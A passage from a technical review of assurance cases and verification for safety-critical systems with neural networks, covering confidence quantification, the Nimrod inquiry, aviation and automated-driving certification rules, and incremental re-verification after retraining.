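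One counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer technique and the claim that engineers have dealt with all identified hazards. There are 21 hazards, and Graydon and Holloway made the formal verification evidence for one of them almost worthless. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what is known about it:

| Version of the argument | Calculated support for the top claim |
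|---|---|
| 21 hazards, good evidence for all | 0.801 |
| 21 hazards, evidence for one discredited | 0.765 |
| Same system, but 19 hazards merged into one | 0.079 |

In the second row, the technique still rates the argument as acceptable because good evidence about other hazards hides the problem. In the third row, it rejects the argument, although the two rows differ only in how somebody divided the list.

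Other results are just as strange. In one Bayesian network, reducing confidence that the hazard list is complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system is safe only from 90% to 86%. Another technique could rate a hazard log as highly trustworthy even if the engineers who wrote and checked it were both incompetent, because it considers only whether information about their competence exists, not what that information shows.

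Averaging works particularly badly for formal verification. One of the twelve techniques calculates confidence in a computation as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof. The embedding gap can produce a perfect proof of a completely wrong specification. With equal weights, the computation would then get a middling score, when the score should be close to zero.

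Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the techniques work. Only two had been tested on people. In one study, 31 master's students in three groups judged example arguments. When a student judged the same conclusion twice, the answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on a five-point scale, and the technique's answers differed from the students' by about as much. But the researchers used the same experiment to set the technique's parameters and to assess it. In the other study, 21 safety experts gave their opinion of the technique after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but the study did not test whether it does.

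In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) disagree with the conclusion that numbers should be avoided. They point out that words can mislead too. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that numbers contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers relied on calculated risks despite their engineers' concerns about cold seals.

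One of Bloomfield and Rushby's two earlier methods multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims. The other added up the doubts, the same worst-case rule that ScenicProver uses for combining contracts. Both give very low confidence for large arguments. With 100 independent claims at 99% each, multiplication gives 37% for the top claim and adding the doubts gives 0%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, partly because the results hardly depend on the content of the argument.

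Their new method takes into account why a claim has several subclaims. Some subclaims cover different circumstances. Others address the same concern in different ways, in which case a second subclaim should increase confidence. Suppose testing would find 90% of the possible faults and static analysis, which examines code without running it, would find 80%. Together they would find at least 90%, even if static analysis found nothing new, and 98% if the two are independent. Multiplying the figures as if both had to succeed would give 72%.

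Bloomfield and Rushby say the new method isn't vulnerable to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This is probably in large part because reviewers must accept every step as logically sound and deal with the known defeaters before they calculate a number. The argument with one discredited piece of evidence would fail before that calculation, however good the evidence for the other 20 hazards.

This answers the counterexamples well, but not the broader objection that nobody has shown the numbers to be accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests, and a method can avoid every known counterexample and still fail all of them. Different people should reach similar results for the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should score about the same, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents.

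Bloomfield and Rushby rely less on numerical confidence estimates than some earlier proposals did. They describe the estimates as subjective judgements that supplement the logical review, and use them to find weak parts of an argument or to decide how much evidence a less critical system needs. That seems reasonable, because an error in an estimate used this way matters less than an error in a score that decides whether an aircraft may fly.

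### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot air duct. The danger came from decades-old design decisions.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and had missed the risk of the fire that destroyed the aircraft. When BAE Systems handed over its part of the work, about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and about 30% were "unclassified". He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and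 prevented the accident.

The people involved had largely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. The 3/p rule shows how weak that inference is. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a catastrophic fire, the record supports a rate below one in 100,000 hours. That limit is 10,000 times higher than one in a billion, and engineers cannot use the record to assess a hazard that grows as the aircraft age or that modifications introduce.

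In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson of MIT argued that this kind of failure is built into the method. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to evidence that it isn't, a tendency called confirmation bias. In traditional hazard analysis, analysts instead look for ways the system could cause harm. Leveson wanted people writing safety cases to do the same, by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

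Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod case shows what happens when people do the work badly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would concentrate on the risks. A safety case is also supposed to include a hazard analysis, not replace it. Graydon and Holloway say that safety cases differ from other approaches mainly in the document itself, which records the hazards, the controls and why the controls are adequate.

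The defeaters and countercases of Assurance 2.0 come close to what Leveson asked for, and writing down the reasons for doubt at least lets an outsider see which ones nobody considered. But a reviewer who thinks the system is "safe anyway" can treat the search for defeaters as a formality, as the Nimrod team did when listing hazards.

It is also unclear whether other approaches suffer less from the bias. A team collecting the evidence required by DO-178C wants approval as much as a team writing a safety case, although the standard gives it less freedom to choose favourable evidence. Leveson identifies a plausible mechanism, but experiments are needed to show how much harm it does in practice compared with the alternatives.

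### Do assurance cases find hazards or improve decisions?

The NASA report *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017) is the most direct attempt to find out whether assurance cases deliver the benefits claimed for them. The team surveyed more than 50 publications, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and organised the results around seven claimed benefits. For each benefit, they collected the proposed mechanism and the evidence for and against.

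This design can show why experienced people value the method and where they have seen it go wrong, but not that an assurance case helps a project find more hazards than it would have found without one. Practitioners who have built a career on the method may also be biased in its favor.

In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts. They generally found assurance cases useful for explaining safety arguments and managing safety issues across disciplines, but complained of poor tools, weak integration with the rest of development and a shortage of experienced people. These interviews are evidence about communication and practical difficulties more than about safety.

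Attempts to reduce confirmation bias have had even less testing. In one technique from Graydon and Holloway's review, assessors give one score for how sufficient the evidence is and another for how insufficient it is. Its developers reported, based on preliminary experience rather than a controlled experiment, that this helped reviewers resist the bias.

Accident statistics don't settle the question either, since the fall in British offshore accidents after Piper Alpha has no comparison group. Graydon and Holloway suggest comparing the assessed confidence in past systems with their later accidents. That would take a long time, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

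A controlled experiment would be faster. Researchers could give several teams the same system with known hazards hidden in its design, then ask some to write an assurance case and others to follow a conventional checklist. They could count the hazards each team finds and see whether independent reviewers reject unsafe versions of the system more often when they have an assurance case to read. Interviews and opinion surveys can't replace this comparison, however many practitioners take part.

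## What do certification authorities accept?

Regulators have to judge applications before anyone has run such an experiment. European and American aviation authorities are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm, and they judge a learned component mostly against lists of objectives. New United Nations rules for self-driving vehicles let software do all the driving and require a safety case for approval. Formal verification is optional in both industries. The British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in 2024, but these are general advice rather than licence conditions.

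### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA chose to write guidance before approving applications. That guidance is based on learning assurance, the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this work must give adequate confidence that the component meets its requirements, handles inputs it wasn't trained on and tolerates small disturbances.

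Engineers usually draw a conventional project as a V. The left arm leads down from the requirements for the aircraft to the code, and the right arm leads up through tests of the code, the system and the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for learning, so the drawing becomes a W. For a runway detector, engineers would start down the first arm by writing the detector's requirements and ODD, then collect and check the images. They would train the network at the bottom and verify it on the second arm, using images not used in training. At the middle peak, they would have a network that works on a development computer. The third arm leads down to software for the aircraft's computer, and the fourth leads up through tests of that software and the system around it.

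Many of EASA's objectives resemble the AMLAS stages, but one demands more. It calls for a quantified generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the network can do on new inputs than on the developer's data. The simplest bound uses a test set. If n independent test images come from the same conditions as the images in service, then with 95% confidence

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n).

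For 10,000 images, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a detector that fails on 1% of the test images has a true error rate of at most 2.2%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million images. Tighter formulas exist for rare errors, but they also need independent images from the right conditions.

Applicants typically combine such tests with theoretical analysis, which can include robustness guarantees, so formal verification could contribute here. EASA is exploring formal methods, runtime monitors and automatically generated test data as acceptable evidence. For a camera network, formal verification would contribute little as long as proofs cover only tiny regions around individual images.

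Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the evidence EASA wants as a set of objectives, not as an assurance case. However, EASA (2026) expects a clear link between this evidence and the aircraft's safety assessment, and an assurance case could provide that link.

At first, EASA will accept learned components only below level B, and only if developers trained them in advance on labelled examples. Developers also can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is one part of a larger system. This could be a problem for an approach that Dmitriev and colleagues considered, in which several dissimilar level D components share a level C function. EASA's rule doesn't clearly exclude this approach, but the developer would need good evidence that the components fail on different inputs.

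EASA also sorts applications by the role people play. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or act under their supervision, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The agency warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little.

Early applicants don't have to wait for final rules, because EASA can agree special conditions with each of them. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of that year. In September 2026, EASA described its AI work to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities and listed guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product. There may still have been one, but EASA would probably have mentioned it.

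The proposed rules are in NPA 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that EASA published on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover the areas of aviation that the Act identifies, and EASA wants to extend the framework to other areas later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, but in its September account it lists only the first and otherwise mentions "future rulemaking activities". It also published a proposed third issue of its guidance on 3 June 2026.

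The September paper applies much the same rule as DO-178C to AI tools that companies use in their own work. If a company relies on a tool's output and nobody independently verifies it, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A language model that translates requirements into formal properties would therefore need qualification unless engineers verified every formula.

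### The cruise-level adviser

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses individual projects to develop general rules. If a project raises a question that existing rules don't answer, the applicant and the FAA settle it in a document called an Issue Paper. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA plans to begin with narrow functions at low assurance levels and with networks that stay fixed after approval.

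Bezzecchi and colleagues give the example of Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A small neural network does the work of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the function is at level D.

Collins submitted a white paper that described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy the existing regulations, and recorded the agreement in an approved Issue Paper. The Issue Paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not treat the network being only one part of the software as a reason to relax its requirements.

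Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that developers can certify new machine-learning algorithms under existing processes. One of the three authors works for Collins. The project was also about as favourable a case as possible. The older algorithm presumably gives a correct answer for any input, which the new one's output can be checked against, as the lookup table did for ACAS Xu. A bad suggestion would probably waste fuel rather than endanger anyone. The project also avoided the low-level requirements that make level C difficult, so it provides little evidence about that level.

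Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list formal verification among the evidence for the project, although verifiers work best on small networks of this kind. The authorities may have the least need for proofs about the networks that are easiest to verify.

### Should a standard judge the process or the network?

Both authorities want a shared standard, so that developers don't have to certify the same product in two ways. In 2019, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States set up a joint committee, which is writing a standard that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target date for publication. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In autumn 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Worked examples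 are due in June 2027. EASA was already worried in 2025 that the standard would arrive too late to support EASA's rules.

The standard's first issue covers only networks that are trained by supervised learning and don't change in service. Developers must still analyse what happens if the function fails, and they can't use the standard if that analysis gives level A or B. Boeing's collision-avoidance network would be excluded at any level because it was trained by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for the second issue.

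The ED-324 draft treats a model and the data processing it needs as one unit, called a machine learning constituent, so developers would also have to assure the scaling software that caused trouble in the windy-road example. The existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware stay as they are, and ED-324 adds a layer between them.

The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the network that goes into the aircraft. It wants each applicant to write requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and show that the deployed system meets them. The last column of this table gives evidence that could support each one:

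| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | how closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | tests on labelled data |
| Behaviour | what the model does inside and outside its ODD | tests, or proofs for networks with few inputs |
| Expected error | statistical measure of the error on new inputs | an independent test set |
| Level of confidence | statistical assessment of how good an output is | comparison of stated confidence with actual errors |
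| Sensitivity | how much the output changes when the input changes | local robustness proofs |
| Data completeness | whether the data cover all valid inputs | coverage analysis of the ODD |

The objection is serious. SMIRK's developers completed every stage of AMLAS, yet the finished system rejected images of the construction worker far too often. A reviewer who checked only that they had completed each stage would have missed this.

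SAE International and EUROCAE defend a process standard by arguing that a systematic approach limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and that developers can match the amount of work to the possible harm. A process standard also fits the standards that aviation already uses. Testing only the finished product can't provide enough evidence for demanding targets, as the 3/p rule shows.

A test score also means little without the network's history. Dmitriev and colleagues used their airport-sign reader's failures on the test images to decide what to correct. An assessor could find this in the process records, but couldn't know it from only the reader's final version and its score.

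The two positions overlap. ED-324 includes verification of the trained model and a check that the installed version is faithful to it, and the FAA considered the training procedure when it assessed the cruise-level adviser. A sensible standard could use the FAA's six characteristics as requirements and keep the process objectives to show that the evidence is trustworthy. The harder problem is that nobody can say how much of either approach is enough for level C, because neither has a service record like DO-178C's.

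The committee drew on AMLAS, but the draft it presented in 2025 is organised by objectives, like DO-178C. With either document, an assurance case could still explain why meeting the objectives is sufficient for a particular aircraft.

### The UN rules for self-driving vehicles

Vehicle regulators have given the safety case a more central role. On 24 June 2026, the date that Gardner (2026) gives in *UN automated driving regulation*, the UN's forum for vehicle standards, WP.29, adopted its first global rules for automated driving. There are two texts with the same technical basis. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers before the vote, explains how they differ:

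| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Main users | EU, Japan, South Korea and others that approve a vehicle type before sale | United States, China, Canada and others |
| Legal effect | binding once a country applies it, with mutual recognition of approvals | none until a country puts it into its own law |
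| Who reviews the safety case | the type-approval authority | an assessor, depending on the country |

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, despite the vote in June. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and notified the member countries on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. The regulation will become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries object. A country can also accept it but choose not to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which doesn't match the official notice.

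GTR No. 26 has no such date because each country has to act separately. According to a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries are expected to start adding all or part of a GTR to their national rules or explain in writing why they can't. China is already preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft.

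Both texts apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an ODD, including systems that sometimes prompt a person to take over. They don't cover ordinary driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control. The manufacturer has to show in its safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists three sources of test evidence: simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer must also have procedures for managing safety throughout the driving system's life, called a safety management system, which auditors examine. Regulators check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover the conditions it could reasonably foresee. According to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, one of the drafting group's leaders told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the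 safety case, the management system and in-service reports than on fixed pass/fail tests.

Car regulators will therefore consider much riskier uses of neural networks than aviation authorities will. A mistake by a driving system can kill, and its networks have to interpret camera images, while the cruise-level adviser only makes suggestions. The regulators probably differ partly because they compare new systems with different baselines. Human drivers crash often enough that a regulator can approve an imperfect system and still expect fewer deaths, whereas a new component in an airliner has to match an extremely safe system. This is a reason to accept a higher failure rate in cars, but it doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence of what that rate is.

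### How careful is a careful driver?

The comparison with a human driver needs as much interpretation as any other written requirement. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared travels

v + v²/16 metres

before stopping from a speed of v metres per second. From 40 km/h, this is 18.8 metres, so the car hits the pedestrian. From 30 km/h, it is 12.7 metres, and the car stops in time. If a careful driver would have slowed down beside the parked cars, a system that drives past at 40 km/h and reacts as quickly as a person fails the comparison. If a careful driver would also have driven at 40, the same system passes.

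A manufacturer could avoid this choice by comparing crash rates, but ordinary crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so they set the standard too low. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that would have manufacturers explain how they define and apply the comparison. They could combine several approaches, and none would be presumed better than the others. This flexibility makes sense for a technology that is still changing, but it also lets a company seeking approval help set the standard it must meet, so reviewers should look for confirmation bias here first.

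Simulation evidence needs scrutiny too. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, an amendment to the GTR proposed in June 2026 would make manufacturers document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. For SMIRK, those limitations should have included the fact that every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature.

Formal verification doesn't appear in these summaries of the required evidence. The rules leave the argument largely to the manufacturer, so a safety case could still use a proof where one is practical, such as for a backup controller that brakes when the measured distance gets too short. The authority would then need people who can judge whether the proved property matches the claim, a skill that people who audit a company's procedures may not have.

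The argument is hard to divide for an end-to-end system, in which a single AI model performs the whole task from perception to decision. Engineers can't write a contract for the pedestrian detector if the model has no separate detector, so they have to make claims about the driving as a whole and support them mainly with driving tests. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group examine whether such systems need their own requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It was concerned that people can see little of how the model decides, that its behaviour is difficult to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

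### Reports from the road and later changes

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report significant safety events, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs covers the structure of safety cases and includes report templates and the thresholds above which an event counts as critical. A version dated 13 November 2026 went to WP.29's meeting later that month.

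Serious crashes are too rare to give early warning, so the European Commission is studying indicators that measure risky situations before anybody is hurt. In data from human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it rated a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. These results are useful, but an automated car can fail in ways that people rarely do. For example, a car whose network doesn't recognise construction workers might hit a worker even though it had kept a perfect distance from the vehicle ahead.

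The US agency is also asking for comments, until July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases. No federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force when Inside Global Tech described the UN drafts in May 2026. A manufacturer in the United States may therefore write a safety case to sell cars abroad before any American rule requires one.

The rules for modifications are less settled than those for initial approval. UN Regulation No. 156 already covers software updates, but in spring 2026 the drafting group listed "system updates and thresholds" among subjects for further work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The choice of threshold will matter a great deal for neural networks because retraining can change every weight without changing the code. A threshold based on the number of changed lines of code would therefore miss most retraining, while one based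 on any change in behaviour would send almost every retrained network back for review.

In October 2026 the European Commission also proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Cars with the same software share its faults, so a bad update can endanger many people before the first report reaches the authority.

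## How are assurance cases and proofs updated after a change?

After changing a certified system, engineers have to work out which claims and evidence the change has put in doubt (change impact analysis) and then repair the argument. For a learned component, the change may be new weights, a new requirement, a wider ODD, or an environment that has drifted from what the developers expected. For the car on the windy road, these changes have very different effects. The car's safety argument consists of a proof that the network keeps c + 2x − p between −1.25 and 1.25, a proof about the car's motion, and assumptions about the wind and the sensor.

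| Change | Example | What remains true | What needs new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | engineers retrain the controller | the motion proof and the assumptions | the network proof and the tests of the installed program |
| New requirement | the car must stay within 2.5 metres of the centre, not 3 | both proofs, but they don't imply the new claim | the motion proof, and a network proof with limits of ±0.75 |
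| Wider ODD | the wind may shift by 1.5 per step, not 1 | both proofs, but the wind assumption is false | the motion proof, and a network proof with limits of ±0.75 |
| Drifting environment | dirt makes the sensor less accurate | both proofs, but the sensor assumption is false | the evidence about the sensor |

The ±0.75 comes from the motion proof, which calculates the car's greatest distance from the centre by adding the network's limit, the largest wind shift and 0.75 metres for sensor error. The network's limit has to fall from 1.25 to 0.75 to keep this distance within 2.5 metres with a wind shift of 1, or within 3 metres with a wind shift of 1.5. The old network proof is still correct in both cases, but it only proves the limit of 1.25, which is too large.

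Here, a wider ODD tightens the set of acceptable outputs Y instead of enlarging the set of inputs X. For a runway detector, by contrast, a wider ODD usually adds a new kind of image, such as an approach at dusk, for which the developer may have no proof or test.

Drift is the hardest change to notice. It alters no files, so engineers can detect it only by observing the car in use. Drift can also cause the other changes when engineers respond by collecting new data, widening the ODD and retraining the network.

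### From an alarm to a repaired argument

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework for repairing an assurance argument after a change. Their example is a robot that visits four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. If the radiation exceeds one threshold, the robot slows down. Above a higher threshold, it stops and waits for somebody to retrieve it.

Engineers prepare for changes before deployment by attaching machine-readable labels to the goals in the GSN diagram. A label can identify the formal property behind a goal, the monitor that checks its assumptions, or the estimated effort of producing its evidence again. A tool can then use these labels to find the goals that depend on a changed file.

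While the robot operates, monitors compare its behaviour with the design assumptions. If the design depends on a steady supply of radiation readings and the readings stop, a monitor marks the goal as "reopened" and attaches the log. Another type of monitor tracks a goal's confidence score and reopens the goal if the score drops below a threshold such as 0.95, so the monitor can be no more reliable than the score.

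After a software update, a new feature or a persistent alarm, engineers collect the changed models, the logs, any incident reports and the reopened goals. They use the trace links to sort the goals into valid, invalid and uncertain. For each invalid or uncertain goal, they plan a new proof, a simulation or a manual review, and rank this work by effort and importance for safety. Tools can rerun the proofs that need little computation, and people handle the complex or high-stakes claims. When the new evidence is ready, engineers attach it to the goal, increase the goal's version number and restore or adjust the monitor's threshold.

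The team has implemented only the design-time phase, and the rest is still a plan. They used two model checkers, which are programs that explore every state a model can reach. With FDR4, they analysed a model of the robot written in the RoboChart language and showed, among other things, that the safety controller can never get stuck. They used PRISM to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot completes its route without entering a forbidden zone.

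When an engineer saves the file of properties, a plugin reruns PRISM and writes a new GSN argument, with one goal for each property and links to its formula and result. Engineers then add the labels and link the RoboChart results by hand. Learned components, which the robot doesn't have, are future work, as are runtime monitors and automated impact analysis.

As described, the plugin reacts to changes in the property file, not in the model. If an engineer edited only the model, for example to make the battery drain faster, the argument would show the old results until somebody saved the property file again.

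Regeneration also can't repair a formula that doesn't match its requirement. One property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into caution mode. The published formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)],

where F means "eventually", rad = 1 is warning-level radiation and sw = 1 is caution mode. This requires only that the two occur together at some point in the mission. A mission in which the robot ignores the first warning and obeys the second would satisfy it. The plugin would keep the argument perfectly up to date with this formula, and a reader who saw only the description and the latest result would probably not notice the problem.

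Retraining a neural network would change the file that supports every claim about it, so a tool that follows trace links would have to mark all of those claims as uncertain. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found existing impact analyses overly pessimistic, and this pessimism is hard to avoid for a network.

### Choosing what to rerun

GSN and similar notations date from the era of paper documents and refer to engineering files only by name. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer international standard that lets an assurance case point to the files themselves. Its tools, demonstrated for an underwater vehicle, trace a changed file to the claims that depend on it and call a proof assistant to check formal evidence.

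The assurance case for a self-parking car shows how such tracing can avoid unnecessary work. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) write this case as a program in which each goal is a rule with named inputs and outputs. One rule turns the written requirements into formal specifications, which the rules for the car's object detector, path planner and controller take as input. The Evidential Tool Bus runs the rules and calls the tools that produce the evidence.

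If a requirement changes, the Tool Bus always reruns the goals that use the requirements directly, including their validation and translation into specifications. It reruns the goals for the components only if the translation changes. Correcting the wording of "the car shall not collide with pedestrians unless its speed is zero" might therefore require only a new review, while adding a minimum distance would affect every component.

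The tool relies on people to declare and connect the inputs correctly. Sorokin and colleagues' example code for connecting a testing tool reads the specification and the ODD from the same argument, so a wider ODD would never reach the testing tool, yet the claim would appear to have new support. This is probably a mistake in the printed code, but it shows that the connecting software needs checking too. The team integrated one testing tool, wrote the rules by hand and reported no timings, so the study doesn't show how much work the method saves.

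*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method for handling changes a system makes to itself. Developers prepare a partial assurance case before deployment. Each time the system reconfigures itself, software verifies the new configuration and adds the missing evidence to the case.

One example is an underwater vehicle. For every 10 metres it travels, it must take at least 20 accurate measurements, and its sensors must use no more than 120 joules. Suppose it moves at 2 metres per second with a sensor that takes five measurements per second, 90% of them accurate. It covers 10 metres in 5 seconds and gets 22.5 accurate measurements on average. If the sensor slows to four measurements per second, the average falls to 18, which is too few. Slowing the vehicle to 1.5 metres per second raises the average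 to 24, if the accuracy stays the same. At 4 joules per measurement, the sensor would use about 107 joules, so the new configuration meets both requirements. If the software can't find a suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle stops.

This can run without people because the developers know in advance that only the speed and the choice of sensors may change, and they have a model that predicts the effects. ENTRUST also assumes that the requirements and the system under its control are correct. A network retrained on new images doesn't fit this scheme, because no model predicts how it will behave.

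*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes an automatic gate that approves or blocks each new release of an AI system. Each piece of evidence is a record that contains a measured value, the conditions under which the value applies and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file the record describes. When a file changes, the gate re-evaluates only the records that depend on it and reuses the other stored records.

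Zhao illustrates the gate with a chatbot that looks up its answers in a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 with a score of 0.80. The gate calculates a weighted average of 0.92 for the combined collection without testing it. This average is reasonable for the collection but not for the chatbot's answers. If 60% of questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents the chatbot uses is only 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.86.

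The gate also responds to problems after release. In the example, a monitor detects that the chatbot's rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. A rate above 3% alerts the engineers, and a rate above 4% makes the gate reinstall the previous version. Zhao suggests that the errors increased because users had begun to ask about topics that the documents covered poorly. In that case, a rollback might not help, because the previous version would get the same questions. When the environment of a physical system drifts, it may be safer to stop the system or return it to a narrower ODD than to roll back an update.

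### Reusing a proof after retraining

When new weights put every claim about a network in doubt, engineers can save time only by making the new proofs faster than the old ones. They can do this with the ranges that an interval proof computes for each layer. For x between −1 and 1, the hidden units of the absolute-value network lie between 0 and 1, and its output lies between 0 and 2. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, call such ranges state abstractions and reuse them for the new network. They check whether each new layer maps the old range of its inputs into the old range of its outputs. The last layer must produce only acceptable outputs. Each check involves a single layer, so the checks can all run in parallel.

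Suppose retraining raises the first output weight of the absolute-value network from 1 to 1.1:

y = 1.1 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer hasn't changed, so only the last one needs to be checked. Both of its inputs lie between 0 and 1, so its output y is at most 2.1. If the requirement is that y is at most 2.5, this bound completes the new proof. If the limit is 2, the check fails even though the true maximum is 1.1, so a failed check doesn't mean that the network is unsafe. The verifier then has to analyse several layers together or, in the worst case, start again with the whole network.

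The same ranges can help when the set of inputs grows. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and interval bounds show that a unit in the second layer never exceeds 12. If both inputs may go up to 1.1, the interval bound rises to 12.4, which the old proof doesn't cover. But an exact analysis of the first two layers shows that the unit never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof still applies to every later layer and the verifier doesn't have to analyze those layers again.

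Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car whose network takes a camera image and outputs the next point to steer towards. They made four new versions by fine-tuning the network (training it further in small steps). Checking a larger input set took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original verification time. Checking new weights took 4.19% to 37.52%, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The properties held for all the new versions.

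However, the proofs left out the network's convolution layers, which process the image first, because the verification tools of the time couldn't handle them. For the input set, the team recorded the ranges of the numbers these layers produced on the track and widened them slightly. The team also froze these layers during fine-tuning. If the layers had changed, the same images would have produced different numbers, and the old ranges would no longer have described the track. The results are therefore good evidence for fine-tuning the last part of a network, but not for retraining all of it.

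A monitor on the car enlarged the input set whenever an image produced a number outside its recorded range. This is a simple way to detect drift, but because it checks each number separately, it can miss an unfamiliar scene whose numbers are all within range but unusual in combination.

### Reusing the case splits

Branch and bound leaves behind a tree of cases as well as bounds. Suppose the old absolute-value network had to satisfy y ≤ 1.2, and the verifier proved this with interval bounds by splitting on the sign of x. With the new weight of 1.1, the same split gives:

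- If x ≥ 0, then y = 1.1x, which is at most 1.1.
- If x ≤ 0, then y = −x, which is at most 1.

The split still works, but the old bound of 1 is wrong for the first case, so the verifier must recalculate the bounds. Reusing the split lets it skip the attempt to prove the property without one, which would fail, so it analyses two problems instead of three. If the requirement is y ≤ 1, the new network violates it, and the reused split takes the verifier directly to the case that contains a counterexample, such as x = 1.

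*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool built on this idea. IVAN starts from the old tree, removes splits that helped little and prioritizes those that worked well. It recalculates the bounds in every remaining case, so an unsuitable tree wastes time but can't cause a false proof.

The speed-up depends on how much the weights have changed. A value below 1 in this table means that IVAN was slower than a fresh proof:

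| Network and change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, weights rounded to 16 bits | 1.9 to 4.4 |
| Image classifiers, weights rounded to 8 bits | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| ACAS Xu, weights rounded to 16 bits | 9.5 |
| ACAS Xu, weights rounded to 8 bits | 3.1 |
| Image classifiers, random changes of 2% to every weight | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Image classifiers, random changes of 5% | 0.57 to 1.6 |
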